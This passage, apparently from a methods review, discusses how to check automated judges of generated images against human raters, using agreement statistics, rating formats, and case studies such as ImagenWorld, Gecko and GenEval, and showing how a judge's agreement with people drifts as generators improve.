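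People agree much more when the question is narrower. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) uses pairs of pictures in which one matches the prompt and the other looks typical but is wrong. When annotators judged which picture matched better, the average weighted kappa between two annotators was 0.68, although it ranged from 0.41 to 0.87 depending on the two being compared. For *TerraVis* (2026), crowd workers rated whether generated pictures were consistent with how the world works. To improve agreement, the researchers first asked them whether the picture contained any visible violation, yes or no. Agreement on that question, measured with the chance-corrected statistic Gwet's AC1, was 0.60 on one set of prompts and 0.56 on another.

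Allowing a tie can also reveal a difference between people and judges. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, annotators compared how strongly two pictures expressed a value, and could answer "About the same". Their kappa was 0.30. Most annotators chose "About the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs, whereas most of the automated judges did so for 5. In the 30 pairs where the human majority picked a picture, the majority of judges picked the same one 22 times. A question with only two answers would have hidden much of this disagreement.

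These coefficients aren't strictly comparable, and some published values measure something else. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) has only one rater per pair of pictures, so it can't measure agreement on individual pairs and instead computes alpha from the ratings of each image generator. A high value shows that raters tend to favour the same generators, even if they would often disagree about individual pairs. Before relying on a pass, readers should check that the paper reports human agreement on the items the judge scores.

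### What a pass can hide

All three tests use human ratings as the standard, so they can't detect a mistake that people and the judge share. If neither the raters nor the judge notices a sixth finger on a hand in the background, they will all mark the picture as correct, and the judge will look more reliable. Omar and colleagues simulated errors in which people and the model tended to choose the same wrong label. AltRA-Test still accepted the models that made fewer errors and rejected nearly all those that made more, but it did not show that the remaining errors were shared. Only outside evidence, such as a specialist's inspection or a known correct answer, can reveal shared errors.

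If a judge has learned from the same raters who test it, the test may correctly show that the judge can replace one of them. But the result doesn't establish whether it can replace a competent rater in general, which is what developers usually want to know.

The overlap can change the test result. With the shares assumed earlier (50% shared merit, 30% private taste and 20% noise), human alpha is about 0.50 and the mixed panel must exceed 0.45. An imperfect judge that has learned from three experts might have an agreement of 0.40 with an expert outside that group. Its agreement with each of the three would be 1.2 times as high, or 0.48, because it has picked up part of their tastes.

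| Verification panel | Judge's agreement with one expert | Mixed panel's alpha | Verdict with enough pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three experts who supplied the examples | 0.48 | 0.49 | Pass |
| Three new experts | 0.40 | 0.43 | Fail |

Calderon and colleagues' own experiments include this overlap, since their few-shot prompts contained four examples with the majority labels of the same three annotators who then served as the standard. On SummEval, no model passed without the examples, but two did with them. The researchers say this is because the examples brought the models' use of the scale closer to the annotators'. As with SynJudge, only a comparison with new annotators could show whether the models had learned a general standard or the habits of these three.

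Omar and colleagues report a similar case in a dataset on the intensity of loneliness expressed in texts, where the same three people labelled every item with an alpha of 0.90. Five examples raised the mixed panel's alpha for all eleven models, from 0.32 to 0.59 for GPT-5.6 Terra. None of the models passed, but the gains show how much a few examples can convey about how the scale is used in a particular dataset.

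### Running the test with a separate verification panel

The proof that AltRA-Test limits false passes to about 5% in large samples assumes that the model, the prompt and the margin don't depend on the test items. The exemplar panel therefore scores its examples first, and the developers use those, plus any other development data, to choose a judge. They then fix its model, instructions and examples, and choose the criterion, the margin and the number of pictures. The verification panel starts rating only after these decisions are made.

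Each picture needs at least three independent ratings from the verification panel, whose members did not help build the examples and can't see the automated judge's scores. A reasonable minimum is a random sample of 100 pictures for a scale with several steps, or 200 for a yes-or-no question. If the judge scores composition, realism and fidelity to the prompt, each needs its own test, with a correction for multiple testing.

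The developers should compute human alpha before looking at the judge's result. If human alpha is below 0.2, a clearer question or better instructions will help more than running the test. Otherwise, they should run the test once and report both alphas, the 5% quantile, and the number of pictures and raters. If the judge fails and they change its prompt, they will need new pictures for the next test.

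With a panel of three experts, AltRA-Test draws the same three ratings for a picture every time, so a pass means only that the judge could replace one of these three. To support a claim about experts in general, developers need a larger pool, with different members rating different pictures. AltRA-Test can be used with such a pool because it doesn't require a record of who gave which rating. In simulations, it worked equally well when each rater labelled only one item.

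### When another variant fits better

A judge that agrees with people better than they agree with one another is useful for ranking image generators. This is a drawback in studies of how opinions differ, because replacing people with such a judge makes the ratings look more uniform than they are. For these studies, Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence variant, in which the judge may neither lower nor raise alpha by more than the margin.

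This variant needs far more data. In simulations with a slightly wider margin, a model exactly as accurate as the people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. A failure can mean that the judge is worse than a person, better than one, or not tested on enough items.

The group-wise variant is useful when a judge must suit several groups of people, for example when generated portraits will appear in countries with different tastes. Developers run the ordinary test within each group, using at least three ratings per picture from that group's members. Omar and colleagues tried this on conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed when everyone's ratings were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters. With so many groups, a good judge can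 also fail in one by chance.

Developers could use the same method to check whether a judge has picked up the tastes of its exemplar panel. Both panels would rate the same new pictures, and the developers would run AltRA-Test separately on each panel's ratings. They would also resample the pictures to see how much the gap between the judge's agreement with the two panels varies by chance. If the judge agrees clearly better with the exemplar panel, and experts agree with one another equally well in both panels, the judge has probably learned something specific to the people who supplied its examples.

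## ImagenWorld and Gecko: agreement depends on the criterion, the question and the averaging

In *ImagenWorld*, one judge matched people's ratings of a picture's coherence better than the people matched one another, but it did worse than a person on visual defects. Averaging across criteria hides such differences. Measured agreement also depends on how the researchers phrased the question and how many ratings they averaged.

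### One judge, four criteria

*ImagenWorld* has 3,600 tasks, 100 for each combination of six task types and six subjects. Half of the task types ask for a new picture and half for a change to an existing one, and some come with reference images. The subjects range from artworks and photographs to charts and screenshots. The researchers ran 14 generators on these tasks, and 22 annotators, mostly graduate students, rated the results from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

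- prompt relevance, or whether the picture follows the instruction
- aesthetic quality, which includes layout and readability
- content coherence, or whether the parts make sense together (a chart titled "growth" shouldn't show falling values)
- artifacts, meaning visual defects such as garbled text or extra limbs, with 5 for a picture that has none.

Three annotators rated each picture independently, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored it as the judge. The researchers compared each annotator with the average of the other two, and the judge with the same two-person averages, so the judge had no advantage from a larger panel. The table gives the Spearman correlations and the judge's bias, converted to points on the five-point scale.

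| Criterion | One annotator with two others | Judge with two annotators | Judge's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt relevance | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.28 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| Content coherence | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.20 |
| Artifacts | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.24 |
| Overall | 0.68 | 0.72 | −0.08 |

Defects are the judge's weakest criterion once disagreement among annotators is taken into account, and the only one on which it does worse than a single annotator. The formula for exchangeable raters gives a rough estimate of how well the judge tracks the opinion that the annotators share: 0.81 for relevance, 0.77 for aesthetics, 0.74 for coherence and 0.69 for defects. A single annotator would reach 0.77, 0.69, 0.65 and 0.75, respectively. The judge's raw correlation with the annotators is lowest for coherence, but people also agree least about coherence, which limits how highly even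 a perfect judge could correlate with their ratings.

The judge is about a quarter of a point too strict on relevance and about a quarter of a point too lenient on defects. These errors nearly cancel out, leaving an overall bias of −0.08 points, which looks negligible. They also don't show in the judge's overall lead of 0.04 over the annotators.

The judge is lenient because it largely did not penalize flaws that annotators marked down, such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts. This would probably help the generators that produce the most of these flaws. Charts and screenshots contain a lot of text, so a ranking based on them is more likely to be distorted than one based on landscapes.

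Besides judging the images, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the objects that should appear for each task, and annotators ticked the ones that were missing or distorted. They didn't see the judge's scores, but the list may have drawn their attention to the same things the judge checked for, which would raise agreement, especially on relevance. There is no obvious sign that the judge favoured its own model family. One of the generators was Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge's average score for it was lower than the annotators' in four of the six task types.

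### Four ways to ask whether a picture matches its prompt

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, kept to a single criterion, how well a picture matches its prompt, and varied the form of the question. They took 2,000 prompts, half from existing datasets and half written to test particular skills, such as counting or rendering text. Four generators made pictures from these prompts. Annotators then judged the same pictures in four formats, which produced more than 100,000 annotations:

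- a score from 1 to 5
- a mark for each word of the prompt, depending on whether the picture shows it
- yes-or-no questions derived from the prompt, such as "Is there a cat?"
- a choice between two generators' pictures, side by side, with an option for pairs that are too close to call.

| Format | Average alpha, existing prompts | Average alpha, skill prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 0.76 | 0.69 |
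| Yes-or-no questions | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Side by side | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Annotators agreed most when they used the two formats that split the prompt into small parts. To give a single score, annotators have to decide how serious a wrong colour is compared with a missing object, and they may weigh these differently even if they see the same mistakes. Agreement on side-by-side choices was low partly because two pictures made from the same prompt may be about equally good, whereas individual pictures range from clear successes to clear failures.

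The format can also change which picture wins. For a prompt about a cartoon cat dressed as a professor and writing a book, one generator won on the 1-to-5 scores and the other won on the word marks. They tied on both the yes-or-no questions and the side-by-side comparison.

Such reversals can persist with more data. Wiles and colleagues compared Imagen with the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the 1,000 prompts from existing datasets. Stable Diffusion did better on the word marks and the 1-to-5 scores, while Imagen did better on the yes-or-no questions and the side-by-side choices. All four differences were significant at p < 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On the skill prompts, Imagen did better in all four formats.

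The ranking of automated metrics changed too. PyramidCLIP, a variant of the CLIP score, correlated with the 1-to-5 scores at 0.27 on the existing prompts. DSG, which generates questions from the prompt and has a model answer them, reached 0.47. But PyramidCLIP correctly predicted which of two pictures people preferred in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for DSG. One likely reason is that DSG's score is the share of questions answered correctly, so two pictures with the same share tie and the score can't be used to predict a preference.

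High agreement among people doesn't guarantee a high correlation with the judge, either. On the existing prompts, all eight metrics correlated best with the 1-to-5 scores, even though annotators agreed more with each other in the other two formats for single pictures. The best metric, which the researchers developed, correlated at 0.58 with the scores and 0.43 with the word marks. Reporting only one of these figures could make the metric look considerably better or worse.

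Splitting the prompt into questions can also introduce errors, because the questions may be wrong. One prompt was for a bridge with no cars on it. The pictures received perfect or nearly perfect ratings in the word-by-word and 1-to-5 formats, but their yes-or-no scores were only 0.50 to 0.67. The question generator had dropped the negation, producing a question about whether there were cars, so annotators who correctly answered no lowered the score of a correct picture.

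Wiles and colleagues also repeated their analysis on the 1,256 prompts with the least disagreement, and the formats contradicted one another less often. Some of the differences between formats came from prompts that require special knowledge, such as one about a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, or that are open to interpretation, such as "a futuristic sculpture". The filter can remove such prompts, but users may well write them, and a judge's score on the filtered set doesn't show how the judge handles them.

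### Matching the format to the criterion

If splitting up the question helps, the best way to split it may depend on the criterion. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, using six annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning. For each of three kinds of judgement, three generators made pictures from 30 prompts, and all six annotators rated the pictures in two or three formats.

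| What the annotators judged | Format | Alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual defects | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.39 (0.27–0.50) |
| Visual defects | Marking defects with a brush | 0.82 (0.56–0.89) |
| Text in the picture | One yes-or-no question | 0.63 (0.47–0.75) |
| Text in the picture | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) |
| Text in the picture | Word by word | 0.89 (0.79–0.94) |
| Landmarks, styles and named subjects | Yes-or-no question | 0.47 (0.25–0.68) |
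| Landmarks, styles and named subjects | Yes-or-no question with reference pictures | 0.57 (0.47–0.66) |
| Landmarks, styles and named subjects | Similarity score with reference pictures | 0.64 (0.54–0.72) |

For text, the yes-or-no question produced the least agreement, although yes-or-no questions did well in the study by Wiles and colleagues. The difference is that an answer to "Is there a cat?" covers one thing, while an answer to "Is the text correct?" covers a whole sentence, and annotators have to decide for themselves whether one wrong letter is enough for a no.

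In the word-by-word format, annotators mark each expected word as right or wrong, and also mark gaps where the generator has inserted extra text. The score is the number of correct words minus the number of bad gaps, divided by the number of expected words. A five-word sign with four correct words and one bad gap, where a word is repeated, scores (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Because the formula fixes the weight of each mistake, annotators no longer have to judge how serious it is.

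The largest gain was for visual defects, but part of it arises because the brush score measures something different, the share of the picture's area that an annotator marked. Two people who mark different defects of the same size agree perfectly by this measure. A sixth finger adds little to the score because it covers little of the picture, though many viewers would consider it a serious mistake.

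Eldesokey and colleagues also counted extreme disagreements, in which the highest and lowest ratings of a picture differed by at least 40% of the scale. These occurred in 62% of pictures when annotators gave scores and in 0% when they used the brush. With the brush, however, an extreme disagreement requires one annotator to mark at least 40 percentage points more of the picture than another. In the researchers' later evaluation of four generators, all four scored between 0.995 and 0.998 on defects, which suggests that annotators marked 0.5% or less of the average picture. A 40-point gap would therefore be very rare however much they disagreed. The researchers take the high scores as a sign that generators now make few low-level errors, but the scores could also mean that area is a poor measure of how bad a defect is.

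Reference pictures helped mainly by enabling annotators to answer the question. Annotators chose "Unsure" 63% of the time without them and 2.5% of the time with three beside the question. The gains in alpha are less certain because the intervals overlap.

The study also concludes that agreement stabilises with four or five annotators, based on repeatedly drawing smaller groups from the same six people. This method shows how much agreement depends on which of the six are chosen. It can't show whether designers or ordinary users would have rated the pictures differently, because all six had similar training.

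When the researchers had three vision-language models follow the same procedures, the models' judgments correlated moderately to strongly with the annotators' on most of the factual skills. Correlations were much lower for aesthetic quality and camera properties, such as whether a picture is a close-up. The models couldn't use a brush, so the researchers used a separate defect detector for that task. It had been trained on pictures from older generators, and it agreed poorly with the annotators. An automated judge may therefore be unable to use a format that makes people more consistent.

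### Instructions for a verification panel

First, the panel and the judge must answer the same question. If the judge gives one score for defects and the experts mark areas with a brush, a low correlation may mean only that the two measure different things. If the experts work better in a more detailed format, the judge should use it too, or the researchers should decide in advance how to convert the answers into a score.

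For factual criteria, experts can answer several small questions, and the researchers can then combine the answers with a formula. Someone should first check the questions against the prompts, particularly those with negations. Experts also need reference pictures for anything they might not recognise, and an "Unsure" option so they don't have to guess. Composition and beauty don't divide obviously into parts, so a scoring guide that describes each step is still the practical choice for them, and the human baseline will be lower.

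The format should also fit how developers will use the judge. Experts' scores for single pictures suit a judge that will accept or reject pictures, and side-by-side choices suit one that will compare generators. Wiles and colleagues recommend using at least one format of each kind if money is short.

Researchers should choose the rating format by trying several on pictures outside the verification set. If they collect ratings in four formats and report the one in which the judge does best, they have tuned the validation to the judge, even if they haven't changed the judge.

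### What spread and averaging do to a correlation

A correlation depends on which pictures are in the set, even when the judge and the question stay the same. For pictures made from text alone in *ImagenWorld*, the judge's scores correlated with the annotators' scores at 0.81 for the generator Infinity but only 0.39 for GPT-Image-1. GPT-Image-1 was the best generator in this group, and nearly all of its pictures received high scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, its human scores had a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.24 for Infinity.

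If the judge's errors stay the same size while the spread of human scores shrinks by a factor k, a correlation ρ becomes

ρ′ = kρ / √(1 − ρ² + k²ρ²).

With k = 0.10/0.24 and ρ = 0.81, the result is 0.50, so the narrower spread alone could explain about three-quarters of the drop from 0.81 to 0.39. The annotators also found these pictures harder to tell apart, with an alpha of 0.52 for GPT-Image-1 compared with 0.78 for Infinity. A judge will look worse when tested only on strong generators than when tested on a mixture of strong and weak ones.

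Averaging has the opposite effect, because random errors on single pictures partly cancel out. In *ImagenWorld*, ten generators made pictures from text. The judge's correlation with the annotators on single pictures, calculated separately for each generator, has a median of 0.77. When each generator's scores are averaged first, the judge's ranking of the ten generators correlates with the annotators' ranking at 0.92. The same judge gets a higher correlation because ranking ten averages is easier than ranking single pictures. Even at 0.92, the judge clearly misplaced the generator UNO, ranking it eighth when the annotators ranked it fifth.

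*GUI-GenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher correlations. It tests whether image generators can imitate the screens of an app, for example by drawing what appears after a user taps a button. Four experts scored 100 samples from each of five generators, using the same criteria as the automated judges. For each generator, the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between the experts' averaged ratings and the automated scores. The correlations ranged from 0.958 for LongCat-Image to 0.993 for Nano Banana Pro.

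Averaging over four experts explains some of this, because it raises the highest correlation a judge can reach. The annotators' agreement on defects in *ImagenWorld* implies that the scores of two annotators correlate at about 0.57. A perfect judge would then correlate at 0.75 with one such annotator and at 0.92 with the average of four. A judge could reach 0.993 only if the scores of two experts correlated at 0.94 or more, and even 0.958 would require at least 0.73. The app experts must therefore have agreed unusually well, unless the correlations come from averages over several samples. Li and colleagues don't report how well the experts agreed, but they list this as something that would complement their check.

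The spread of scores probably contributes as well. Each generator's 100 samples came from five kinds of task in two languages, and some tasks were much harder than others. The generator Bagel averaged between 9 and 37 points out of 100, depending on the task and language. Suppose a judge and the experts correlate at only 0.60 within each task but agree perfectly on each task's average score. If the variance between tasks is three times the variance within them, the correlation over all the samples is (3 + 0.6)/(3 + 1) = 0.90. Most of that would come from recognising which tasks had gone badly, which is much easier than telling apart two attempts at the same task. Correlations within each task would show whether the judge can also tell such attempts apart.

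The paper also reports one correlation per generator without breaking it down by criterion, so a weakness like the leniency on defects in *ImagenWorld* could go unnoticed.

Li and colleagues caution that correlation is not score agreement. In their results, three judges scored Nano Banana Pro on tasks that required a sequence of five screens. Gemini 3 Pro gave it 69 points out of 100, GPT-4o gave it 88 and Qwen3-VL gave it 92. The 23-point gap between the lowest and highest scores is more than one point on the original scale from 0 to 5. All three judges could still correlate almost perfectly with the experts, because a constant difference doesn't lower a correlation. But a developer who required 80 points would reject the generator if Gemini 3 Pro were the judge and accept it with either of the others. Finding the judge closest to the experts' standard would require knowing each judge's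 bias.

### When judges agree with one another

Several automated judges cost far less than a panel of experts, but agreement among them is not a reliable sign that they are right, as *Whose Values Are Generated?* shows. The study examines the cultural values that generated pictures convey, such as whether a classroom scene shows the teacher and pupils as near equals. The table shows how well three annotators and three judges agreed on which picture in each of 60 pairs expressed a value more strongly.

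| Comparison | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator with annotator | 54% | 0.30 |
| Judge with judge | 74% | 0.55 |
| Gemini with the annotators' majority | 50% | 0.30 |
| Muse with the annotators' majority | 37% | 0.14 |
| Luna with the annotators' majority | 37% | 0.12 |
| Judges' majority with the annotators' majority | 38% | 0.15 |

The judges agreed with one another much more than the annotators did, but mostly on answers that people rejected. The main reason is that the judges almost never called two pictures equal. A majority of the judges did so for only one of the 30 pairs that a majority of the annotators considered equal.

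A majority vote among the judges reached a kappa of 0.15, half of what Gemini reached alone, because voting removes only the errors that judges make independently. If every judge's threshold for a noticeable difference is too low, the majority's will be too.

The best judge also depended on the question. In another part of the study, the judges decided only whether a picture expressed a value, and the researchers compared 720 of these decisions with human labels. Gemini had the lowest kappa, 0.43, while Luna had 0.67 and Muse 0.70. Gemini's lead in the first experiment could be due to chance, since it was based on only 60 pairs, but there is no reason to expect that the best judge for one question will also be the best for the other.

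The human labels in this second part also depended on the evidence annotators were given to review. Models first proposed evidence for each value, such as a teacher leaning towards a pupil who is speaking, using the picture in one version and only a description of the scene in the other. Annotators reviewed the two lists separately, which produced two sets of human labels for the same 60 pictures. The picture-based method had a kappa of 0.65 with the labels from its own list and 0.45 with those from the other list. For the description-based method, the figures were 0.58 and 0.29.

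Some of this drop is expected, because the two lists draw attention to different details. But the annotators also started from suggestions by the models they were checking, and they added only 17 pieces of evidence that no model had proposed. Having a few annotators describe the pictures without any list would show how much the suggestions influenced the labels.

For the scientific figures in *Can AI Draw Science?*, the only evidence so far that the automated judges are reliable is their agreement with each other. GPT-4o and Gemini scored figures from three systems on whether the content was correct, whether the layout made sense, and whether the drawing followed the conventions of its field. Their scores correlated at 0.58 to 0.63. This is very weak evidence of how well either would agree with scientists, because two judges that correlate at 0.60 with each other could both correlate with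 people at anything from zero to 0.89.

The spread between the systems may also explain much of the 0.58 to 0.63 correlation. On drawing conventions, a specialised system averaged 0.98 out of 1, while two general image generators averaged 0.51 and 0.48. Two judges' scores would correlate substantially if both judges rated the specialised system higher, even if they disagreed about every other difference. Because that system's scores are so close to the maximum, the scale may be too coarse to separate it from another strong system.

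In the benchmark's planned human study, at least three annotators would rate a sample of the figures on the same criteria. The study would report how well the annotators agree with one another and how well the automated scores match the average human rating. It was still under way when the paper appeared in June 2026. Separate correlations for each of the three systems would also be useful, because they would show whether the judges can tell a good figure from a poor one made by the same system.

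## GenEval: a validated judge that stopped agreeing with people

A judge's measured agreement with human raters applies only to the kind of pictures those raters saw, and generators keep improving. GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, shows how badly outdated such a measurement can become. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) still reports GenEval scores from the original judge.

### The judge and the study behind it

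*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) contains 553 short template-based prompts, such as "a photo of a red bicycle". They cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counts from two to four, colours, relative positions, and two objects in different colours.

The judge is a program built around an object detector, not a vision-language model. The detector, trained on photographs to recognise 80 kinds of object, outlines and labels the objects in a picture. The program then counts the outlines and uses their coordinates to work out the objects' positions. To check a colour, it cuts out the object, fills the background with grey and has CLIP choose among ten colour names. A picture passes only if it matches everything in the prompt.

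For the validation, five crowd workers described each of 1,200 pictures, 400 from each of two generators and 400 real images from the web. The judge agreed with the workers on 83% of pictures, while pairs of workers agreed with each other on 88%. The judge's agreement was 91% on the 860 pictures where all five workers agreed, which implies about 64% on the other 340.

Ghosh and colleagues set two of the judge's thresholds using the same annotations, which could have inflated the agreement. But on annotations left out of the tuning, agreement on counting stayed at 82%. The judge was also stricter than people, which was a more important warning. It passed 50% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, while people accepted 57%. For the other generator, IF-XL, the figures were 61% and 72%.

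### The gap on newer generators

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Three annotators judged whether each picture matched its prompt, and the majority answer was used. A separate question about picture quality helped them judge the match independently of quality.

| Generator | Passed by judge | Accepted by people | Gap (points) | Gap if the judge always erred on 17% |
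|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 | 14.7 |

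Papers often report gains of two or three points on GenEval, so an 18-point gap can easily hide or reverse a real difference. The judge scored Gemini clearly below Qwen-Image and Bagel, but people rated it level with Qwen-Image at the top. When the generators received longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, people accepted 95% to 97% of the pictures from the four newest ones, so the benchmark had almost no room left to show improvement.

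Kamath and colleagues attribute the gap to generated pictures looking less and less like the photographs the detector learned from. In one picture by Bagel, the detector labelled a correctly drawn toothbrush as a bird. Some of the judge's rules are also too rigid. If a suitcase is under a table, the boxes around the two objects overlap so much that the judge will probably fail the picture.

However, the gap would have grown even if the judge had stayed exactly as good as it was. At release it disagreed with people on 17% of pictures. Suppose it always wrongly fails 17% of correct pictures and wrongly passes 17% of incorrect ones. If people accept a share h of a generator's pictures, the gap is

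0.17h − 0.17(1 − h) = 0.17(2h − 1).

The two kinds of mistake cancel out when half the pictures are correct, but when 93% are correct, nearly all the mistakes are good pictures that the judge failed. The expected gap, in the last column of the table, is within four points of the actual gap for every generator. Better generators could therefore account for most of the growth in the gap. Only Flux and Gemini exceed the expected gap by more than a point, as they would if their pictures were unusually hard for the detector.

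Whatever the cause, a failing verdict is now much weaker evidence that a picture is wrong. The judge failed 24.6% of Gemini's pictures, while people rejected 6.9%. If we treat these scores as shares of the pictures, people accepted at least 72% of the ones the judge failed. For a generator that gets half its pictures right, a judge with a 17% error rate would be wrong about only 17% of the pictures it failed.

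Percentage agreement barely reflects this change, since it could still be as high as 82% for Gemini, almost the same as at release. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be at most 0.37 for Gemini, whereas the release figures imply about 0.67.

### A second opinion on 227 failures

Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, looked at individual failures. Their system checks each picture against its prompt, then edits or regenerates it until the checks pass or the budget runs out. It scored 90% on GenEval, whose judge failed 227 of its pictures. GPT-5.5 reviewed these and rated 190 (84%) satisfactory. It accepted all 19 pictures that had failed tasks requiring only that one or two objects be present, and 29 of the 41 that had failed on single colours. In one case the judge had counted two apples where GPT-5.5 accepted that there were three.

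This second opinion came from a model, and a different reviewer might have accepted fewer than 190. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) reports that Claude graded generated pictures more strictly than GPT-6 Sol. The result is still plausible, because according to human ratings of Gemini's pictures, at least 72% of the failures were wrong with the original prompts and at least 82% with the longer ones.

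The sample also included only pictures that the judge had failed. GPT-5.5 considered 84% of these failures wrong, but that isn't the judge's overall error rate, and Mun and colleagues warn against reading it as a false-negative rate. Reviewing only failures can raise a generator's score but never lower it. If GPT-5.5 was right every time and all the passes were correct, the system's score would rise from 90% to about 98%. But some of the roughly 2,000 passes may be wrong, and to find out, people would need to check a random sample of them too.

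Mun and colleagues left their GenEval score unchanged and relied mainly on GenEval 2. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) similarly warns that a GenEval score below 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean the pictures are wrong.

### The replacement judge

GenEval 2 has 800 harder prompts, each with three to ten details that a judge can check separately. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five: the number, the colour, the pigs, the jumping and the sheep. The new judge, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, one question about each detail and records the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The average of these probabilities estimates the share of details that are right. Their geometric mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply, is the score for the whole picture.

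Suppose the pigs are standing still, so the probability is 0.05 for the jumping and 0.95 for each of the other details. The ordinary average is 0.77 and the geometric mean is 0.53, whereas people would mark the picture as wrong. With ten details and one such mistake, the geometric mean would be 0.71, so a single mistake lowers the score less as prompts get longer. This helps explain why Soft-TIFA gave Gemini 44.6% for whole pictures when people gave it 31.0%.

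To validate the new judge, Kamath and colleagues had people check the details in pictures for half of the prompts. One annotator checked each picture, because all three annotators had agreed on 91% of a pilot sample. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 94.5% for Soft-TIFA and 92.4% for VQAScore, which asks the same model a single question about the whole prompt.

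These figures have no human baseline and combine easy and hard prompts. People accepted about half of the newest generators' pictures for prompts with three details, but almost none for prompts with ten. A judge can therefore do well partly by giving lower scores to longer prompts. Computing the AUROC separately for each prompt length would remove this advantage. The overall figure also doesn't show that the judge is weak on verbs such as "chasing", for which it gave the four newest generators an average of 31% and people gave them 65%.

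Newer judges can also become less reliable as generators change. Kamath and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen's vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each version had a high AUROC for generators older than itself and a lower one for later generators. A higher share of correct pictures could explain GenEval's gap but not this decline, because it doesn't by itself change the AUROC. But the newer generators' mistakes may simply be harder to spot. Soft-TIFA declined less, though the researchers expect it may also drift as pictures change further.

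### Exemplars also age

A judge with fixed exemplars, such as the one in *AtelierEval*, applies a fixed standard based on a limited range of quality. Suppose its best exemplar, with a score of 5, came from a strong generator of 2025. A few years later, ordinary pictures may look just as good, and the judge may give nearly all of them a 5. Experts who have seen the newer pictures may reserve the 5 for the best. The judge would then score too high and no longer distinguish good pictures from excellent ones.

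The closest evidence comes from judges of text. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem. The right answers were known, so changing human standards could not affect the result. All the judges trained on older models' answers did worse on answers from newer, stronger models. Retraining on newer answers improved every judge's accuracy on them, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so outdated examples were part of the problem, though the newer answers may also have been harder to judge. The retrained judges remained about as good on the older answers. Outdated examples may matter less when there are only a few in a prompt than when they make up a full training set.

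Developers should therefore measure agreement again when important new generators appear, and report it separately for each one. *DefaultShift* (2026) does this for an automatic labeller of object colours, using 300 pictures from an image generator and two faster versions of it. The labeller's accuracy was 93.3% on pictures from the original generator, and 89.5% and 90.7% on those from the faster versions. The larger drop, 3.8 points, has a 95% confidence interval from −4.6 to 12.0, so the labeller may be much less accurate on that version's pictures or no less accurate. Narrowing the interval to about three points either way would take roughly 800 pictures per generator.

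If developers tuned the judge on the first panel's ratings, they also need to recruit new verifiers. But if both the pictures and the people change, either change could be the cause of a drop in agreement.

People accepted 57% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 in the first GenEval study and 42.5% in the second. The studies used different pictures, questions and annotators, and without ratings of a common set of pictures we can't tell which of these differences mattered. The growing gap within the second study is easier to interpret because annotators answered the same question about all eight generators.

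### Detecting a change in people's standards

People can also change their minds about the same item. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six ideas from an AI system and one written by people. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, but the researchers didn't know it would return.

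The repeated idea's rating rose by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. Individual ratings were much less stable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 between the two rounds, where 1 would mean identical ratings. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a change in one person's rating is unlikely to be random variation only if it exceeds 4.4 points.

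Between the rounds, the researchers tuned the AI system's selection of ideas to the first ratings. The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but after the researchers subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The higher scores may only reflect more lenient rating. A real gain of 0.29 is still possible, because a correction based on one repeated idea per person is very noisy.

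Image researchers can have experts re-rate more items, since looking at a picture takes less time than reading a research proposal. If image ratings were as noisy as the proposal ratings, researchers would need about 200 repeated ratings, or nearly 70 pictures for each of three experts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.44 points. A shift in the experts' overall strictness would change only the judge's bias, but a change in what they look for would also affect its correlation with them.

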